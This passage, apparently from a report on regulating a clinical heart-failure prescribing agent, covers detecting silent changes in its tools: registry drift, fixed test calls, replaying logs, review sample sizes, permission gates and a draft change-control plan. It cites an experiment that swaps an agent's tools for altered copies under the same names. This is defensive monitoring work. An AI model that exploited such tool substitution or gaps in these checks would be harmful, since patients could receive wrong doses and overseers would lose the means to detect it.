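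Such changes are common among public tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public registry for the Model Context Protocol. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry does not store tool definitions, so a manufacturer would have to fetch and save them itself. Many of the changes may be harmless rewording, and the vendor of a clinical database is probably more careful than a typical volunteer developer.

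A snapshot of a tool's listing cannot reveal a change in the tool's answers. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same inputs to 59 tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different answers over time although their recorded version numbers stayed the same. Three of these report weather or air quality, so their answers should change. Three others changed only the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation, apparently because it installed a different version of a supporting library. The seventh recommends pages of technical documentation, and by day 55 its answers differed from the originals as much as the researchers' measure allows. An interaction database's answers could also drift while its version number stayed the same.

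The remedy is to send each tool fixed test calls and compare the answers with saved ones. Chen and colleagues tried this with an agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some of its tools, including a medical calculator, with altered copies under the same names. The check reduced the number of wrong results the agent received from 93 to 20, and the number of affected tasks from 15 to nine. It raised no false alarms on unaltered tools. The agent's task completion rate did not reveal the problem. The remaining 20 wrong results all came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour. One was a unit converter for which the software could generate only seven different test calls, none of which used an altered conversion.

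A prescribing agent can have much better coverage, because its manufacturer knows which answers matter. Suppose the heart-failure agent adjusts ten drugs and the interaction database covers 2,000. Just under 20,000 pairs include at least one of the ten, and a program could check them all every night. If a warning about spironolactone and trimethoprim were deleted, the program would detect it within a day. It would miss a fault that appears only in patients with poor kidney function, unless the manufacturer added such cases to the check. Chen and colleagues used live public tools, but nobody has reported this kind of check on a clinical agent in use.

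### Replaying recorded runs

Test calls can show that a tool has changed, but the manufacturer needs the trajectory to see what the agent did for a particular patient. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording, for every step, who or what acted, the inputs, the tool request and response, and the resulting state.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes how such a record can make replay exact. The software stores each response from the model and the tools under a hash of the request that produced it. During a replay, it looks up the stored response instead of calling the model again, because a live model might answer differently. If the heart-failure agent doubled a dose and the patient's potassium rose, the remedy would depend on whether the agent skipped the interaction checker, ignored a warning or received no warning because the vendor had deleted it, and an investigator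 could see from the replay which of these happened.

The investigator could also rerun the case with last month's database and then with this month's. If the agent doubles the dose much more often with the newer data, the data is the likely cause. The investigator would need to run each version many times because the model's output varies. They would also need a working copy of the old database, because an agent that takes a new path will make queries whose results weren't recorded in the original run.

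Researchers can also grade stored runs by new criteria without repeating them, as *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) points out. For example, when doctors discover a new drug interaction, the manufacturer could search past runs for patients who received both drugs.

These methods depend on complete logs, and existing logs often have gaps. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the software rewrote the logs for cases where the agent's decision varied between runs, and left the lists of tool outputs empty. It also filled in a default decision whenever it could not read the agent's own, so some apparent agreement between runs may have come from these defaults. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found no timestamps in the public collections of agent runs it examined. Without them, nobody could check a rule such as "never raise spironolactone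 unless a potassium test is less than a week old".

### Repeating tests on fixed cases

Hyperscribe is the best-documented example of a deployed clinical agent that is tested repeatedly. It converts the audio of a consultation into structured updates to a patient's chart, such as a new diagnosis or a medication order. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how its maker, Canvas Medical, tests each new version before release. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring guides for 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. Each version produces ten notes per case, and software scores the notes against the guides.

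Over seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%. Nearly all of the gain came in one step, when the company adopted newer foundation models. Changes to the instructions and data format had made little difference. The main concern when a supplier replaces a model is a fall in performance, and the same test would presumably have detected one of that size.

The test also missed problems. Clinicians complained in live feedback that they could not stop a paused recording, an interface fault that a score for a written note could not reflect. They also complained that the agent attributed a relative's illness to the patient. These complaints became rare after Canvas reworded an instruction and switched to a different speech-recognition service. This is a real case of a developer replacing a tool in a clinical agent, but because Canvas made both changes, it is unclear from the feedback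 which one helped.

Several authors work for Canvas, and the 107 feedback comments came from early adopters. Hyperscribe also chooses from a fixed set of chart actions, so its results are weak evidence about agents that find their own tools. Clinicians found treatment decisions, including medication changes, especially hard to turn into scoring rules, which is a more worrying limitation for the heart-failure agent.

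The manufacturer of the heart-failure agent could learn more from the same cases by running them twice, once with the live tools and once with frozen copies from the original assessment. If the score falls only with the live tools, a tool has changed. If it falls with both, the cause is probably the model or its instructions. The FDA's idea of repeating premarket tests after release would be more informative if the tests were run both ways.

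### Thresholds that trigger a reassessment

Monitoring protects people only if someone is required to act when a score falls. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care. Each system's monitoring plan names the measures, the review dates, the person who must respond and the action to take. The framework also includes checks for unintended effects of changes in the surrounding IT systems, which could include a new laboratory formula or a revised drug list.

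Such plans are far from universal. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift.

A threshold can be too sensitive as well as too lax. If the manufacturer tests one measure every night at the usual 5% level, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and staff may start to ignore them. At a 0.1% level, it would expect one roughly every three years, but would need more than twice as many cases to detect the same decline. For the rarest and worst events, a single case, such as an order sent without an interaction check, is enough reason to stop and investigate without a statistical test.

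The manufacturer also has to decide which tools to recheck. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a public registry for 89 days, found that concentrating on tools that have changed before leaves too many changed descriptions unchecked. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text of the description and periodically rechecking the whole list. The heart-failure agent has four tools, so its manufacturer can check all of them.

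### Permissions outside the model

The methods described so far detect a change, but permissions enforced by the surrounding software can prevent some of its effects. Nannini and colleagues recommend issuing credentials only for the action the agent is about to take and authorising each tool call separately. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that takes a similar approach and records a decision for every attempted call, including those it refuses.

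A rise in refusals can also serve as an early warning. If the order-entry gate usually blocks two orders a month for lack of an interaction check and then blocks 20, something has probably changed, and the manufacturer can start investigating even though no patient has received a wrong dose. The gate still misses harmful orders that satisfy every rule.

Hyperscribe already uses a form of this control, since it can issue only predefined commands that the software checks against the patient's chart. Evidence for more elaborate schemes is weaker. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) reports that a scheme with a registry of agents, limits on their permissions and automatic shutdown triggers reduced incidents by 56–63% in a simulation. The researchers assumed the simulation's event probabilities and detection rates, so the figure mainly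 reflects those assumptions.

### How many cases reviewers need

Some errors show up only when a clinician reads the case, and clinicians cannot read every case. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring should be a statistical test. The number of cases the test requires depends heavily on whether the logs record which tool the agent used.

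Suppose the agent makes a clinical error in 2% of cases, and a vendor's update doubles this to 4% in cases that use one particular tool. The number of cases needed to detect the increase is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ is the new one. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.04, n is about 390. Reviewers would expect about eight errors in 390 cases before the update and about 16 after it.

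If 5% of cases use the tool, a reviewer who picks cases at random has to read about 7,800 to find 390 that do. If the logs do not record the tool, the reviewer can only watch the overall error rate. With an error rate of 4% in cases that use the tool and 2% in the rest, the overall rate rises from 2.0% to 2.1% (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 4%). Detecting that shift takes about 123,000 cases.

The table assumes that clinicians review 100 of the agent's 2,000 monthly cases (5%). The cost per review is the US$9.17 that evaluators received per assessment in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Reading an agent's full trajectory would probably cost more.

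| How reviewers choose cases | Cases needed | Time at 100 a month | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cases that used the altered tool | 390 | 4 months | $3,600 |
| At random, with the tool recorded | 7,800 | 6.5 years | $72,000 |
| At random, with the tool not recorded | 123,000 | About 100 years | $1.1 million |

The manufacturer therefore also needs to log the tool's version. Otherwise it cannot separate cases before the update from those after it, and the test is impossible.

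These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the manufacturer knows the 2% baseline exactly and reviewers catch every error. If the manufacturer has to estimate the baseline, it needs about 900 cases from before the update and 900 from after it. If reviewers miss half the errors, the observed rates are 1% and 2%, and the number of cases needed rises from 390 to about 790. The formula also uses a normal approximation, which is rough when the expected number of errors is as low as eight.

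Even four months is a long time for a dangerous fault to continue, so hospitals would do better to pool their cases. Fifty clinics with 2,000 reviews each would produce 390 cases involving the tool in two or three days. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, has proposed registries that combine results from several health systems, along with periodic retesting on existing data. Pooling works only if the clinics use the same version of the tool and log its use the same way.

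### A draft change plan for the heart-failure agent

These methods could form the core of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *ClinicalBench* (2026) sketches one for a system that answers questions from patient records but is not in clinical use, and lists the system's retrieval policy among the parts the developer could modify. The draft below also covers the agent's tools. Its numbers are illustrative, and the manufacturer would have to justify them to the regulator.

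| Part of the plan | Draft rule | What existing law recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tool classes | The manufacturer may replace the dose calculator or interaction database with one that has the same inputs, units and coverage. It may not add a tool that takes a new kind of action. | A US plan can list specific changes. The AI Act exempts changes foreseen in the first assessment. |
| Entry tests | The agent must call the checker in all 300 simulated cases with a dangerous interaction, with the tool list shuffled. Clinical errors must not exceed those of the original or the latest version by more than a set margin. | A US plan must fix its tests and pass marks in advance. |
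| Version pinning | The agent uses a fixed model version, saved tool listings, locked supporting libraries and the manufacturer's own copy of the database. | The FDA expects manufacturers to know which versions of bought-in software they use. |
| Stop rules | Prescribing stops if any order bypasses the interaction check, a tool listing changes unexpectedly or the database copy is more than 14 days old. | The FDA can require notice if a device with a plan does not work as intended. The AI Act will require that people can interrupt a high-risk system where appropriate. |
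| Rollback | The previous approved version stays ready, and staff can restore it within an hour. | Under US guidance, restoring the original specification rarely needs a new submission. |

Existing US law already accommodates most of this plan. The largest gap is in the MDR. Without the proposed reform, a class III agent would need its notified body's approval for a new dose calculator, even one that had passed every entry test. No regime sets numerical limits for the stop rules, such as the maximum age of a drug database.

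The pinning rule covers supporting libraries because of the reinstallations in Chen and colleagues' study. It needs an exception for new warnings, which should reach the agent after only a short test.

Rollback needs similar care, because restoring last month's database would bring back the deleted warning about spironolactone and trimethoprim but remove any warnings added since then. The manufacturer should restore the missing entries and keep the new ones. Rollback also cannot undo a dose a patient has already taken. The logs would have to identify everyone whose prescription relied on the faulty version, so that a clinician could contact them.

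Patients still need care after a stop rule takes effect. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) argues that monitoring is not enough without fallback methods. The heart-failure agent could leave existing doses unchanged and refer urgent cases to a doctor, but a clinic that has come to rely on the agent may not have enough doctors. The plan should state how many referrals each clinic can handle, and a clinic that can't handle enough should give the agent fewer patients.

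### Privacy, cost, silent vendors and stale tests

Detailed logs create a privacy risk because they copy parts of patients' records. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority wants an agent's memory to be kept separate for each user, subject to strict retention periods, and erasable. A snapshot of memory would have to meet the same conditions, so a patient's deletion request would have to apply to every saved copy.

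The manufacturer can reduce the risk by setting different storage rules for different parts of the log. The sampling test needs only the tool's name and version, the date and the reviewer's verdict, which the manufacturer could keep for years without names or clinical notes. Replay needs the clinical content, which could stay on the hospital's computers for a shorter time. However, an investigator could not replay a run once the hospital had deleted its content. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends that a record distinguish evidence withheld under a policy from evidence the system never captured.

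Cost is a more serious obstacle for hospitals. Scientific American reports that Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist questioned whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, most health systems do not have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* warns that the burden will be heaviest for institutions with few resources.

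Judging by Hyperscribe's figures, the manufacturer should pay for most of the testing. Its clinicians spent 919 hours on the scoring guides, and testing each new version then cost about $3,600 in computing. A company could spread this modest cost across all its customers, while it would be wasteful for every hospital to repeat the work. But running the full test on every weekly database release would cost about $187,000 a year, so a manufacturer might use cheap test calls each week and run the full test only for larger changes.

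The hospital has to do some of the monitoring itself, because only its staff can see local outcomes or know that the laboratory has changed its formula for kidney function. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for monitoring drift and system stability, and the organisations that adopt the product responsible for monitoring the safety of clinical workflow. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests settling the division of responsibilities in procurement contracts. A hospital could then refuse to buy an agent whose maker will not share its test results.

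Monitoring is harder when a vendor refuses to give notice of updates, but the manufacturer can still run nightly test calls. The vendor's licence might limit automated queries, and the calls detect a change only after it has reached the agent. At 2,000 reviews a month, the agent would handle about 67 patients between nightly checks. A pinned copy of the database removes that delay, so a manufacturer should prefer a vendor that allows copying, even if a rival's database is slightly more complete. If no vendor allows it, the agent should propose doses for a clinician to approve instead of prescribing.

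Test sets become unreliable because medicine changes and because cases can leak into a model's training data. When a new guideline permits 50 mg of spironolactone at a higher potassium level, an agent that follows it will fail an old case whose answer key gives 25 mg. The manufacturer has to revise the key and rescore the agent's old version, or the old and new versions' scores will not be comparable.

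*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends pairing fixed cases with clinicians' review of fresh ones. The fixed cases detect known failures that return, while the fresh ones show whether the test still represents current patients. If a language model does the scoring, it can change as well, which the manufacturer can check by having it rescore cases that clinicians have already marked.

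Some tests stay valid longer because they don't need an answer key. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes methods from software testing that check whether results from different runs relate to each other as they should. For example, if a patient's kidney function worsens and nothing else changes, the agent should not recommend a higher dose of spironolactone. That rule is likely to stay valid through many editions of the clinical guideline, and a program can check it on new patients without needing a clinician to write the correct answer.
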